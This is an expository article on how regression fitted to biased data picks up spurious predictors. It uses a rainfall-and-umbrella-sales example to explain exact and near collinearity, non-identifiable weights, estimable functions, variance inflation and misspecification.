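# Spurious correlations and non-identifiability in regression fitted to biased data

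## Regression, causal and spurious predictors, and biased training data

Regression is a statistical method for predicting a numerical outcome from other measured quantities, the predictors. An agronomist might use it to predict the yield of a field from rainfall, temperature and soil acidity. Linear regression, the simplest kind, multiplies each predictor by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. With two predictors $c$ and $s$, the prediction is

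$$\hat y = w_c\,c + w_s\,s .$$

Fitting the model means choosing its weights using the training data, a table of past cases that lists the predictors and the outcome for each case. The usual method, least squares, chooses the weights that minimize the average squared difference between prediction and outcome across all rows. Squaring treats overshooting and undershooting alike and gives large misses disproportionate influence, so a miss of 3 adds nine times as much to the average as a miss of 1.

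The fitted weights depend on only a few averages. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together and low together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals −1 or 1 only when the two quantities lie on an exact straight line. The covariance matrix, written Σ, is the table of all the predictors' variances and covariances. If every quantity is measured from its own mean, the least-squares weights depend only on Σ and the covariance of each predictor with the outcome.

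*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the usual distinction between causal and spurious correlations. A correlation is causal if changing one variable by intervention also changes the other, and spurious if it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. A spurious correlation can still be useful for prediction. In one of the paper's examples, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, but moonlight would still predict the tides fairly well because the moon affects both reliably.

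Unreliable associations cause the trouble, and machine-learning researchers often include unreliability in their definition of "spurious". Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe features as spurious because their correlations with the outcome tend to change when real-world data shift. A causal predictor affects the outcome, whereas a spurious predictor is correlated with it in the training data without affecting it, so the correlation may vanish in other data.

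### Rainfall and umbrellas

Let $c$ be rainfall in a district over a growing season and $s$ the number of umbrellas sold there. Both are in standardised units, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that $c = 1$ means a season one standard deviation wetter than average. Crop yield, counted from its own average, is

$$y = 2c .$$

Umbrellas have no effect on crops, but in the training data people buy them in exact proportion to the rain, so $s = c$ in every row and all four entries of Σ equal 1. This is an extreme case of collinearity, an exact or nearly exact linear relation among predictors.

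On the training data, a model that predicts $2c$ and one that predicts $2s$ agree in every row and have zero error, as do infinitely many blends of the two. Their predictions can differ once a retailer runs an umbrella promotion and sales stop following the weather. In a dry season with $c = -1$, the shops might sell an above-average number of umbrellas, $s = 1$. The yield is −2, which the first model predicts correctly. The second predicts +2 and misses by 4, a squared error of 16.

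The training distribution gives the probability of each combination of rainfall, sales and yield. Here it is biased, meaning that the predictors are more strongly correlated in it than they will be where someone uses the model. Can a model learn from such data alone to use $c$ and not $s$?

If the rainfall and umbrella columns are identical, swapping their headings changes none of the numbers in the table. The numbers therefore provide no basis for giving one column more weight than the other, and any preference comes from the fitting rule. The weights are not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data and the assumptions of the model do not determine them uniquely. Anyone who knows what an umbrella is can tell which column to favour, but that knowledge is not in the table. Real predictors are seldom exact copies of each other, and much then depends on how far they differ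 and in which rows.

### Where spurious associations come from

*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's proposal that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause, and that the correlation disappears once the common cause is given. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both. Once the pressure is known, the barometer doesn't help predict the storm, which is just as likely if the barometer is broken and fails to fall. The principle concerns true probabilities, not coincidences in a small sample. Philosophers dispute its scope, with quantum entanglement as the best-known difficulty, but it is adequate for rainfall and umbrellas.

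By definition, a spurious predictor does not cause the outcome. The two are correlated either because the outcome causes the predictor or because they share a common cause. If they share a common cause, it matters a great deal whether the dataset has a column for it.

In the running example, umbrella sales follow rainfall, rainfall drives yield, and once rainfall is given, sales carry no further information about the harvest. If sales also vary a little independently of rainfall, least squares with unlimited data finds the right weights, 2 for rainfall and 0 for sales. The only difficulty is that $s$ and $c$ may be too close to separate. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that if the expected outcome given all the predictors is the same everywhere, ordinary error-minimising fits reach the correct predictor with enough data.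 The data must cover the whole range of predictor combinations, and exact recovery requires that no two candidate models tie on average error. The umbrella example fails both conditions when $s = c$, because the records lie on a single line and the models $2c$ and $2s$ have the same error.

Suppose instead that sales are an effect of yield. A good harvest leaves farmers with money, and some of them buy umbrellas. Real yields also depend on pests and seed quality, so umbrella sales now provide information about yield that rainfall does not. Least squares therefore gives $s$ a nonzero weight, which improves the predictions. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) uses an example of this form, with a predictor computed from the outcome plus noise. The fit is unique, but its predictions go wrong when the link from harvest to umbrella sales changes.

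A hidden cause can have a similar effect. Suppose richer districts buy more umbrellas and more fertiliser, and the table records neither wealth nor fertiliser. The regression again gives umbrella sales a weight, this time because they correlate with fertiliser use. A hidden cause can also distort the weight of a genuine cause. If altitude affects both rainfall and soil quality, a regression without altitude attributes part of the soil's effect to rainfall. Ahuja and colleagues show that when the spurious predictor is an effect of the outcome, or shares a hidden cause with it, ordinary fitting stays biased even with infinite data. These arrangements can therefore produce a single wrong set of weights, whereas a spurious predictor that merely follows the causal one leaves the weights ambiguous.

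The way records are selected for the table can also create an association. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, list selection as a mechanism alongside common causes and effects of the outcome. If an archive kept only the seasons in which sales matched rainfall, $s$ would equal $c$ even with no causal link between them. If selection depends only on the predictors, it leaves the same ambiguity as when sales follow rainfall. If it also depends on yield, sales can become correlated with the part of yield that rainfall doesn't explain, which biases the fit.

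Kaur and colleagues find that one can infer the mechanism from the data under special conditions but not in general, so otherwise someone has to supply that knowledge. They add that the type of relation between one attribute and the outcome is easier to obtain than a full causal diagram.

### Too few records, biased records, and a model of the wrong form

Discussions of spurious correlation often group together problems that need different remedies. For instance, Ye and colleagues classify limited data, imbalanced groups and sampling noise all as selection bias.

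Sampling noise comes from having too few records, and collecting more fixes it. Suppose someone tracks 1,000 normally distributed quantities that are unrelated to yield over 20 seasons. By chance, about one of them will have a correlation with yield stronger than 0.68, positive or negative. Over 2,000 seasons, that threshold falls to about 0.07. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes how the same effect depends on the number of variables, with the largest sample correlation among unrelated variables growing as more are added.

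Collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce bias. If $s = c$ in every row, $2c$ and $2s$ give identical predictions whether there are ten rows or a million. Arjovsky observes that in most real problems data are abundant but not necessarily of the right kind, and Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, trace unstable associations to the periods, regions and strategies of data collection. Adding rows in which the predictors differ does help. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) states that to distinguish spurious features from stable ones, a model needs training samples in which the spurious correlation fails.

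In principle, a minority of examples that break a spurious correlation can be enough to keep a model from relying on it. Arjovsky considers a program that must tell cows from camels in photographs, where 90% of the cows stand on green pasture. Because the animal's shape predicts the label perfectly and the background does not, the best fit with unlimited data relies on shape. With limited data and a very flexible model, this is no longer guaranteed, and the program may well rely on the grass instead.

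The remaining failure, misspecification, is a difference between the form of the model and the true relation. Suppose yield levels off in very wet seasons, so that

$$y = 2c - 0.3\,(c^2 - 1),$$

and suppose umbrella sales level off as well, with $s = c - 0.1\,(c^2 - 1)$. If rainfall follows a normal distribution, the correlation between $s$ and $c$ is about 0.99. A linear model has no term for the curve, but the small gap between sales and rainfall has precisely the missing shape. The least-squares solution is $w_c = -1$ and $w_s = 3$. It is unique, it fits every record without error, and its weight on rainfall has the wrong sign. During a promotion, one extra unit of sales would raise the predicted harvest by three units while the real harvest stayed put.

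*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (2020) describes this as unstable features acting as proxies for omitted nonlinear functions of the stable ones. Shen and colleagues prove that when predictors are nearly collinear, a slight misspecification can distort the weights without limit, even with an infinite sample. Collecting more seasons would still give the −1 and the 3. Adding the curved term to the model would remove the error, but someone would have to know to add it.

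### Why a held-out sample does not reveal the problem

Practitioners usually check a model by setting some records aside at random, fitting on the rest, and measuring the error on the held-out records. This is an in-distribution test, because the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different distribution. Arjovsky gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Testing it on new UN documents is in-distribution, while testing it on requests typed by ordinary users is out-of-distribution, because they use different words and looser sentences. Researchers often use the word "environment" for a setting, such as a place or a period, with its own data distribution.

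A random split copies the bias into both the training and held-out records. If $s = c$ in all the records, then $s = c$ in the held-out records, and the model $2s$ has zero error on them. The held-out score is an average over the combinations of rainfall and sales in that sample, so two models that agree on all of those combinations get the same score, even if they predict differently for a dry season with a promotion. Holding out more records makes the score more precise, but it still doesn't test the models on combinations missing from the data.

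Bell and Wang give a real example from medical imaging, taken from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. A neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals, and disease rates differ too. The token remains a good clue on further images from the same hospitals, so using it improves the network's score on an ordinary held-out test. Bell and Wang say that researchers typically investigate spuriousness only when a test set happens to capture the failure.

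Held-out data can even lead to choosing the wrong model. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study regressions in which the outcome depends on a group of causal predictors plus noise, while a group of spurious predictors is correlated with the causal ones but has no effect. To measure reliance on the spurious group, they replace the causal predictors with an independent draw, keep the spurious ones, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original outcome. In the umbrella example, the model $2c$ scores 0 and the model $2s$ scores 4.

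They then vary a ridge penalty, a cost on the sum of squared weights that practitioners add to the squared error, often to improve predictions on new data. With no penalty and enough records to determine the weights uniquely, average reliance on the spurious group is zero. But the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution test error is in a range where reliance is positive and still rises as the penalty increases. Tuning the penalty on held-out records from the biased source therefore produces a model that, on average, relies more on the spurious predictors than the unpenalised fit does.

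## Exact linear dependence: why least squares has infinitely many solutions

Three seasons of records are enough to show what happens to least squares when umbrella sales copy rainfall exactly.

| Season | Rainfall $c$ | Umbrella sales $s$ | Yield $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Since $s = c$ in every row, the prediction $w_c c + w_s s$ equals $(w_c + w_s)\,c$, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the table perfectly. The weights $(w_c, w_s)$ can be $(2, 0)$, which uses rainfall alone, $(0, 2)$, which uses umbrellas alone, the even split $(1, 1)$, or $(5, -3)$, in which umbrellas seem to harm the crop.

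### The normal equations

Least squares minimises the average squared error,

$$L(w_c, w_s) = \operatorname{avg}\big[(y - w_c c - w_s s)^2\big].$$

At the minimum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to each weight is zero. The derivative with respect to $w_c$ is $-2\operatorname{avg}[c\,(y - w_c c - w_s s)]$, and the one for $w_s$ has $s$ in place of the first $c$. Because every quantity has mean zero, these averages of products are variances and covariances, and the two conditions become

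$$w_c \operatorname{Var}(c) + w_s \operatorname{Cov}(c,s) = \operatorname{Cov}(c,y),$$
$$w_c \operatorname{Cov}(c,s) + w_s \operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Cov}(s,y).$$

Statisticians call these the normal equations. For any number of predictors, they are $\Sigma w = b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ lists the covariance of each predictor with the outcome. Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, writes them as $X'X\beta = X'Y$, where $X$ is the table of predictors with one row per record, $X'$ is $X$ with rows and columns exchanged, and $\beta$ is the list of weights. Dividing both sides by the number of records gives $\Sigma w = b$.

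In the three seasons, the averages of $c^2$, $cs$ and $s^2$ are all 2/3, and the averages of $cy$ and $sy$ are both 4/3. Both normal equations therefore read

$$\tfrac{2}{3} w_c + \tfrac{2}{3} w_s = \tfrac{4}{3},$$

or $w_c + w_s = 2$. Two different equations would normally fix two unknowns. Here there is only one equation, written twice.

### Why a linear relation makes the covariance matrix singular

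If Σ has an inverse, the normal equations have the single solution $w = \Sigma^{-1} b$. With two predictors, Σ is singular (has no inverse) when $\operatorname{Var}(c)\operatorname{Var}(s) - \operatorname{Cov}(c,s)^2 = 0$. In the example, both terms equal $4/9$, so Σ is singular.

The same thing happens with any number of predictors. Write $x$ for the list of predictors in a row, and suppose there is a fixed list of numbers $v$, not all zero, such that $v \cdot x = v_1 x_1 + v_2 x_2 + \dots = 0$ in every row. In the umbrella example, $v = (1, -1)$, because $c - s = 0$. Each entry of $\Sigma v$ is the covariance of one predictor with $v \cdot x$. These covariances are all zero because $v \cdot x$ is always zero, so $\Sigma v = 0$. $\Sigma$ therefore has no inverse, since an inverse would have to map zero back to $v$, which is not zero.

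Conversely, if $\Sigma v = 0$, then the variance of $v \cdot x$, which is $v'\Sigma v$, is also zero. Since $v \cdot x$ has mean zero, it is zero in every row, so the predictors obey an exact linear relation. Gundersen proves both directions for $X'X$ in *Multicollinearity*.

An exact linear dependence may involve many predictors at once. Gundersen generates three independent random columns and adds a fourth that is their average. The fourth column's correlation with each of the others is only about 0.58, yet the four columns are exactly dependent. An analyst who looked only for strongly correlated pairs would miss this dependence.

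### The full set of solutions

The null space of Σ is the set of all $v$ with $\Sigma v = 0$. If $w_0$ is one solution of the normal equations, then the solutions are exactly the vectors $w_0 + v$ with $v$ in the null space. The proof takes two lines:

$$\Sigma(w_0 + v) = \Sigma w_0 + \Sigma v = b + 0 = b,$$

so every such vector is a solution; and if $w_1$ is any other solution, then

$$\Sigma(w_1 - w_0) = b - b = 0,$$

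so $w_1$ differs from $w_0$ by a member of the null space. There is always at least one solution to start from, because the average squared error is a quadratic function that cannot fall below zero, and such a function has a minimum.

For the umbrellas, take $w_0 = (2, 0)$. The null space consists of all multiples of $(1, -1)$, so the solutions are $(2 + t, -t)$ for any number $t$. Setting $t = 3$ gives $(5, -3)$, and $t = -2$ gives $(0, 2)$. The vector $(1, -1)$ is an unidentified direction because moving the weights along it changes no prediction on the training data. Each further independent relation among the predictors adds another such direction, so two relations give a plane of solutions instead of a line.

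If sales are proportional to rainfall, with $s = \gamma c$, the solutions are $(2 - \lambda\gamma,\ \lambda)$ for any λ. Here λ is a position on the line of solutions, not a ridge penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this form in a study of programs that learn to act from recorded data. In one of its examples, a model of a car, trained only on data from rainy days, predicts that the car will slow down whenever the wiper is on.

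Their lemma, however, is exact only when sales follow rainfall without any remainder. It is stated for sales with a random remainder, $s = \gamma c + \varepsilon$, where not every λ is optimal as claimed. The weights $(2 - \lambda\gamma, \lambda)$ then predict $2c + \lambda\varepsilon$, which raises the average squared error by $\lambda^2 \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda = 0$ is the only optimum. The proof relies on ε averaging to zero, but squared error also depends on its variance.

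### One flat valley

It is tempting to picture $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ as the bottoms of two separate valleys, with a ridge between them and a risk that the fitting program gets stuck on the wrong side. There is no ridge. For the three seasons,

$$L(w_c, w_s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(w_c + w_s - 2)^2 .$$

The weights add up to 2 everywhere on the straight line from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, so the error is zero along it. The error rises only when the sum changes, so the error surface is a straight trough with a level floor. At $(2, 2)$, for example, the error is 8/3.

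More generally, for any least-squares solution $w_0$ and any other weights $w$,

$$L(w) = L(w_0) + (w - w_0)'\,\Sigma\,(w - w_0).$$

The last term is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, so it is never negative. This makes $L$ convex, meaning that the error at a blend of two sets of weights is never greater than the same blend of their errors. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

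If $w$ is also a least-squares solution, the last term must be zero, so the two models make the same prediction in every row. *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) uses this argument to prove that all least-squares solutions have the same fitted values and the same errors. This holds even when the fit isn't perfect. If pests add noise to the yields, the floor of the trough is above zero but still flat.

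A program that returns $(0, 2)$ has therefore minimized the training error. Running it for longer or restarting it from a different point cannot lower the error, although the fitting method does affect which of the minimizing solutions it returns.

### What the data still determine

All the solutions satisfy $w_c + w_s = 2$, so the sum of the weights is identifiable even though neither weight is. The prediction is also identifiable for any input with $c = s$, as in the training data. For example, every solution predicts a yield of 6 for a season with $c = s = 3$, which is wetter than any in the table. Whether 6 is correct depends on the yield staying linear that far out. The solutions give different predictions only when sales and rainfall differ.

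Statisticians have a general rule for which combinations of weights can be estimated from the data. *The Four Types of Estimable Functions*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, calls a linear combination of the weights estimable if it is the expected value of some linear combination of the outcomes. The coefficients of an estimable combination must therefore be a linear combination of the rows of $X$. In the example, the rows are $(-1, -1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose linear combinations all have the form $(k, k)$. The sum $w_c + w_s$, with coefficients $(1, 1)$, is therefore estimable, but $w_c$ alone, with coefficients $(1, 0)$, is not.

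Equivalently, a combination of the weights is estimable if and only if it stays the same when the weights move along any vector in the null space. Moving the weights by $(1, -1)$ leaves their sum unchanged but raises $w_c$ by 1. For every weight to be estimable, the null space must contain only zero. The lecture notes *Gauss-Markov Theory* state this condition as $X$ having full column rank.

The estimable combinations of weights are not always obvious. In an example from SAS with three predictors, $x_3 = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, so the null space consists of the multiples of $(2, 3, -1)$. None of the three weights is estimable on its own, but $\beta_1 + 2\beta_3$ and $\beta_2 + 3\beta_3$ are. So is $3\beta_1 - 2\beta_2$, which doesn't include $\beta_3$.

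By the same rule, a new record would help if its row were not a multiple of $(1, 1)$. For example, a dry season with an umbrella promotion has $c = -1$, $s = 1$ and $y = -2$. Its row $(-1, 1)$ adds the equation $-w_c + w_s = -2$, which together with $w_c + w_s = 2$ gives $w_c = 2$ and $w_s = 0$. Without noise, this one season is enough to determine both weights.

### More records from the same source

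A new season with $s = c$ adds only the equation $(w_c + w_s)\,c = 2c$, which every solution already satisfies.

If the yields contain noise, more records improve the estimate of the sum. With rainfall of variance 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error of the estimated sum is about 0.1 after 100 seasons and 0.01 after 10,000. In both cases, $w_s$ could still be any real number.

*On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (Finocchio and Krivobokova, 2025) analyses a small model of this kind using the full distribution of the data, so the analysis doesn't depend on sample size. Two of the model's predictors have correlation $\rho$ and may both affect the outcome, with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. At $\rho = 1$, infinitely many pairs of weights produce the same predictions, and only the component of the weights along the shared direction $(1, 1)$ is identifiable.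 In the umbrella example, $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, but the records would be identical if rainfall and umbrellas each had a weight of 1.

Prior beliefs do not solve this problem, because the data cannot correct them. Christensen splits the weights into a part that affects the distribution of the outcomes and a part that does not. He points out that the data do not change a Bayesian's probability distribution for the second part given the first. One agronomist may be sure that umbrellas do nothing for crops, while another is sure that the two weights are equal. After enough seasons, the first will conclude that the weights are $(2, 0)$ and the second that they are $(1, 1)$, and more seasons with $s = c$ will not bring them closer.

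Least squares also has infinitely many solutions when there are fewer records than predictors. Suppose sales vary freely, but there is only one season on record, with $c = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $y = 2$. The only condition is $w_c + 0.5\,w_s = 2$, which again has a line of solutions, including $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Here the sample covariance matrix is singular, although that of the underlying distribution is not. An ordinary second season from the same source will almost certainly have a different ratio of sales to rainfall, which makes the solution unique.

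A dataset can have both too few observations and redundant predictors. With 1,000 predictors and 20 seasons, the null space has at least 980 dimensions. If two of the predictors are exact copies and there are no other linear relations among the predictors, collecting more seasons shrinks the null space to one dimension but no further.

### Relations that hold by definition

Some exact linear relations don't affect predictions for new data. In an example Gundersen uses, a house-price table might list floor area in both square feet and square metres. The separate weights on the two columns are meaningless, but predictions don't suffer because the two areas are proportional for every house.

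Categories often produce the same situation. Suppose a model predicts the yield of a field as a baseline plus an effect for its region, with equal numbers of fields in three regions whose average yields are 10, 12 and 17. That makes four weights for three averages. Christensen lists four common ways of choosing among the solutions, which here give:

| Choice | Baseline | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
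| Zero baseline | 0 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Baseline at the overall average | 13 | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| North as reference | 10 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| South as reference | 17 | −7 | −5 | 0 |

The weights in every row of this table predict 10, 12 and 17, and put the South 7 above the North. The weights are ambiguous because each field belongs to exactly one region, so the three region columns always add up to 1, the value of the baseline column. This will also be true of every future field, so at worst someone will read the 7 in the third row as the effect of the South by itself, when it is the difference from the North.

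*Estimation and Inference with Non-full-rank Models* lists three ways to proceed in such cases: rewrite the model with fewer weights, impose a constraint on the weights, or draw conclusions only about estimable combinations. All three are safe for regions. For umbrellas, merging the two columns into a single predictor with weight 2 would also fit the data perfectly. But $s = c$ holds because of how shoppers behave, not by definition, so the merged predictor is undefined once sales stop following the rain.

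### When the relation is not linear

The problem concerns linear relations only. Suppose the shops also sell their umbrellas as sunshades, so that sales are high in both wet and dry seasons and $s = c^2$. Rainfall then determines sales completely. In the three seasons sales are 1, 0 and 1, or 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3 when measured from their mean. Their covariance with rainfall is zero, as is their covariance with yield, and the normal equations become

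$$\tfrac{2}{3} w_c = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \tfrac{2}{9} w_s = 0 .$$

The only solution is $(2, 0)$. The square of rainfall is not a constant multiple of rainfall, so fitting a model that is linear in $c$ and $s$ gives each column a unique coefficient.

Now suppose the agronomist suspects that yield depends on rainfall in a curved way and adds $c^2$ as a third predictor. This column is identical to the sales column, so weights of 5 on sales and −5 on $c^2$ cancel in every season, as do any other two weights that add up to zero. Whether the weights are identifiable therefore depends on the predictors in the model as well as on the records.

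This limits how much a better model can help with misspecification. In the earlier example, where yield and sales both levelled off in wet seasons, the linear fit gave the wrong weights $w_c = -1$ and $w_s = 3$. Adding $c^2 - 1$ as a predictor allows the model to represent the correct weights, which are 2 for rainfall, 0 for sales and −0.3 for $c^2 - 1$. But sales, which were $c - 0.1\,(c^2 - 1)$, are now an exact linear combination of the other two predictors, so the old weights, with 0 for $c^2 - 1$, fit just as well. Ruling them out also requires data from seasons in which sales depart from their usual curve, or a reason from outside the data to leave sales out.

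### Ill-posed problems

Mathematicians call problems like this one ill-posed. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems*, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists for all admissible data, the solution is unique, and it is stable, meaning that small enough changes in the data change the solution as little as one likes. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. The definition comes from the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who thought that any mathematical problem arising from physics ought to be well-posed. *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (2026) notes that his early work required only existence and uniqueness, and that he emphasised stability later.

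Least squares always has a solution, but the solution is not unique when the columns of the table are exactly linearly dependent. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, equate uniqueness with identifiability, which in linear regression requires linearly independent columns. They reserve "estimability" for problems that satisfy all three of Hadamard's conditions, a stricter use than SAS's.

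Almasy (2009) observes in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* that narrowing the set of models can often make the solution unique. Requiring $w_s = 0$ leaves only $(2, 0)$, and requiring $w_c = 0$ leaves only $(0, 2)$. The training error is zero in both cases. Stability is harder to restore than uniqueness when the data contain measurement errors, and it becomes the main concern once sales depart slightly from rainfall.

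## Strong but imperfect dependence: why the weights become unstable

Real umbrella sales never follow rainfall exactly. Shops run out of stock, and some people buy an umbrella in a dry month. Let $c$ and $s$ still have mean 0 and variance 1, but let their correlation ρ be slightly below 1. Yields now also contain noise ε from pests and seed quality, so that

$$y = 2c + \varepsilon ,$$

where ε has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of both predictors. The numerical examples below use $\sigma^2 = 1$. The covariance matrix is

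$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $\operatorname{Var}(c)\operatorname{Var}(s) - \operatorname{Cov}(c,s)^2 = 1 - \rho^2$ is no longer zero. Σ therefore has an inverse, and with unlimited data the only least-squares solution is $(2, 0)$. With a table of ordinary size, the estimate can still land a long way from it.

### Two directions, two eigenvalues

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For Σ,

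$$\Sigma\,(1, 1) = (1+\rho)\,(1, 1), \qquad \Sigma\,(1, -1) = (1-\rho)\,(1, -1).$$

The eigenvalues are the variances of the data along these two directions. The coordinate $u = (c+s)/\sqrt2$ has variance $1+\rho$, and $d = (c-s)/\sqrt2$ has variance $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.99$, these are 1.99 and 0.01, so the records form a long, thin cloud around the line $s = c$.

The error surface has the same two directions. By the formula in the previous section, changing the weights from $(2,0)$ by a vector $v$ raises the average squared error by $v'\Sigma v$. Adding $t$ to both weights raises it by $2t^2(1+\rho)$, while moving $t$ from rainfall to umbrellas raises it by only $2t^2(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $t = 1$, the increases are 3.98 and 0.02. The floor of the trough, which was level when $s = c$, now slopes very gently down towards $(2,0)$.

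### The variance of the umbrella weight

One can write any prediction $w_c c + w_s s$ as $w_u u + w_d d$, with $w_u = (w_c + w_s)/\sqrt2$ and $w_d = (w_c - w_s)/\sqrt2$. Since $u$ and $d$ are uncorrelated, least squares in a large table estimates each of their weights almost as if the other predictor were absent. The estimate of $w_d$ misses the true value by

$$\frac{\operatorname{avg}(d\,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(d)} .$$

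The numerator is an average of $n$ independent products, so its variance is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. Dividing by $\operatorname{Var}(d)^2 = (1-\rho)^2$ gives $\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$ for the variance of the estimated $w_d$. The same steps give $\sigma^2/(n(1+\rho))$ for $w_u$. Because $w_s = (w_u - w_d)/\sqrt2$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_s) = \frac12\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{n(1+\rho)} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)} .$$

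The weight on rainfall has the same variance. The standard error, the square root of this variance, is the typical size of the miss.

| Correlation ρ | Standard error of $w_s$ with 1,000 records | Records needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | about 530 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | about 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.71 | about 50,000 |

At ρ = 0.999, one table of 1,000 records might give weights $(w_c, w_s)$ of $(2.7, -0.7)$ and another $(1.3, 0.7)$. The errors in the two weights have correlation −ρ, so they nearly cancel in the sum $w_c + w_s$, which stays close to 2 with a standard error of about 0.03.

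These errors barely affect predictions on data from the same source. Each direction adds its variance in the data times the variance of its weight to the expected excess error, and the eigenvalue cancels in this product: $(1-\rho)\cdot\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho)) = \sigma^2/n$. The two directions together add about $2\sigma^2/n$, or 0.002 with 1,000 records, whether ρ is 0 or 0.999.

### The part of sales that rainfall does not predict

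The same formula follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which states that a predictor's weight in a multiple regression can be found in two steps. We first regress that predictor on all the others and keep the remainder. We then regress the outcome on the remainder, and the slope is the predictor's weight.

For umbrellas, the best prediction of $s$ from $c$ is $\rho c$, and the remainder is $r = s - \rho c$, with variance $1-\rho^2$. The weight on sales is

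$$w_s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, y)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)} ,$$

which is 0 in the full distribution, since $r$ has no correlation with rainfall or with the noise. All the evidence about $w_s$ comes from the occasions when sales were higher or lower than the rainfall would suggest. At ρ = 0.99, these departures make up 2% of the variance of sales. A regression on a single predictor estimates its slope with variance $\sigma^2/n$ divided by the predictor's variance, which again gives $\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho^2))$.

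Statisticians call the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ the variance inflation factor, or VIF. With more than two predictors it is $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of one predictor's variance that the others explain. At ρ = 0.99 the VIF is about 50, so 1,000 records determine the weight on umbrellas only as well as 20 records with uncorrelated predictors would. Because $R^2$ uses all the other predictors, the VIF also detects dependences that don't show up in any pair of columns, such as the one created by Gundersen's column of averages. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 17* (2015) recommends looking at the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero to find which columns are involved.

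The lecture also mentions the folklore that a VIF above 10 indicates serious collinearity, but the lecturer could find neither its origin nor a justification for it. A fixed threshold makes little sense because the standard error also depends on the noise and the number of records. A VIF of 10, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.95, gives a standard error of 0.5 with 40 records and 0.01 with 100,000. A large VIF doesn't violate any assumption of the regression.

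### How many models are nearly as good

Suppose an analyst accepts any model whose average squared error is at most $e$ above the minimum. Moving $t$ from rainfall to umbrellas costs $2t^2(1-\rho)$, so $t$ can be as large as

$$\sqrt{\frac{e}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

in either direction. With $e = 0.02$, which is 2% of the noise variance, $t$ can be 0.1 at ρ = 0, 1 at ρ = 0.99 and about 3.2 at ρ = 0.999. In the last case the acceptable models run from $(5.2, -3.2)$ to $(-1.2, 3.2)$. The full set is an ellipse around $(2, 0)$, and its long axis grows as $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive the same growth for two correlated predictors. They use the common name "Rashomon set", after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

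Held-out data can sometimes distinguish near-optimal models. At ρ = 0.99, the even split $(1, 1)$ has an average error of 1.02, against 1.00 for the true weights. On 1,000 held-out records, each score fluctuates by about 0.045, so the two scores look alike. Comparing the models record by record removes most of the shared noise and leaves a standard error of about 0.009 on the difference of 0.02, which makes it just detectable. But a fitting rule that also favors some other property, such as smaller weights, can still move a long way along the valley while barely increasing the training error.

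### Model errors that more data do not remove

So far the model has had the right form, and the noise has averaged out as $n$ grew. Shen and colleagues, whose result on nearly collinear predictors came up earlier, add a third term to the outcome:

$$y = w \cdot x + w_0 + b(x) + \varepsilon , \qquad |b(x)| \le \delta .$$

Here $x$ is the list of predictors, $w_0$ is a constant and $b(x)$ is whatever the linear model gets wrong. The paper's Proposition 1 bounds the shift $\Delta$ between $w$ and the slopes of a least-squares fit with infinite data. The length of $\Delta$ is at most $\delta/\gamma$, where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

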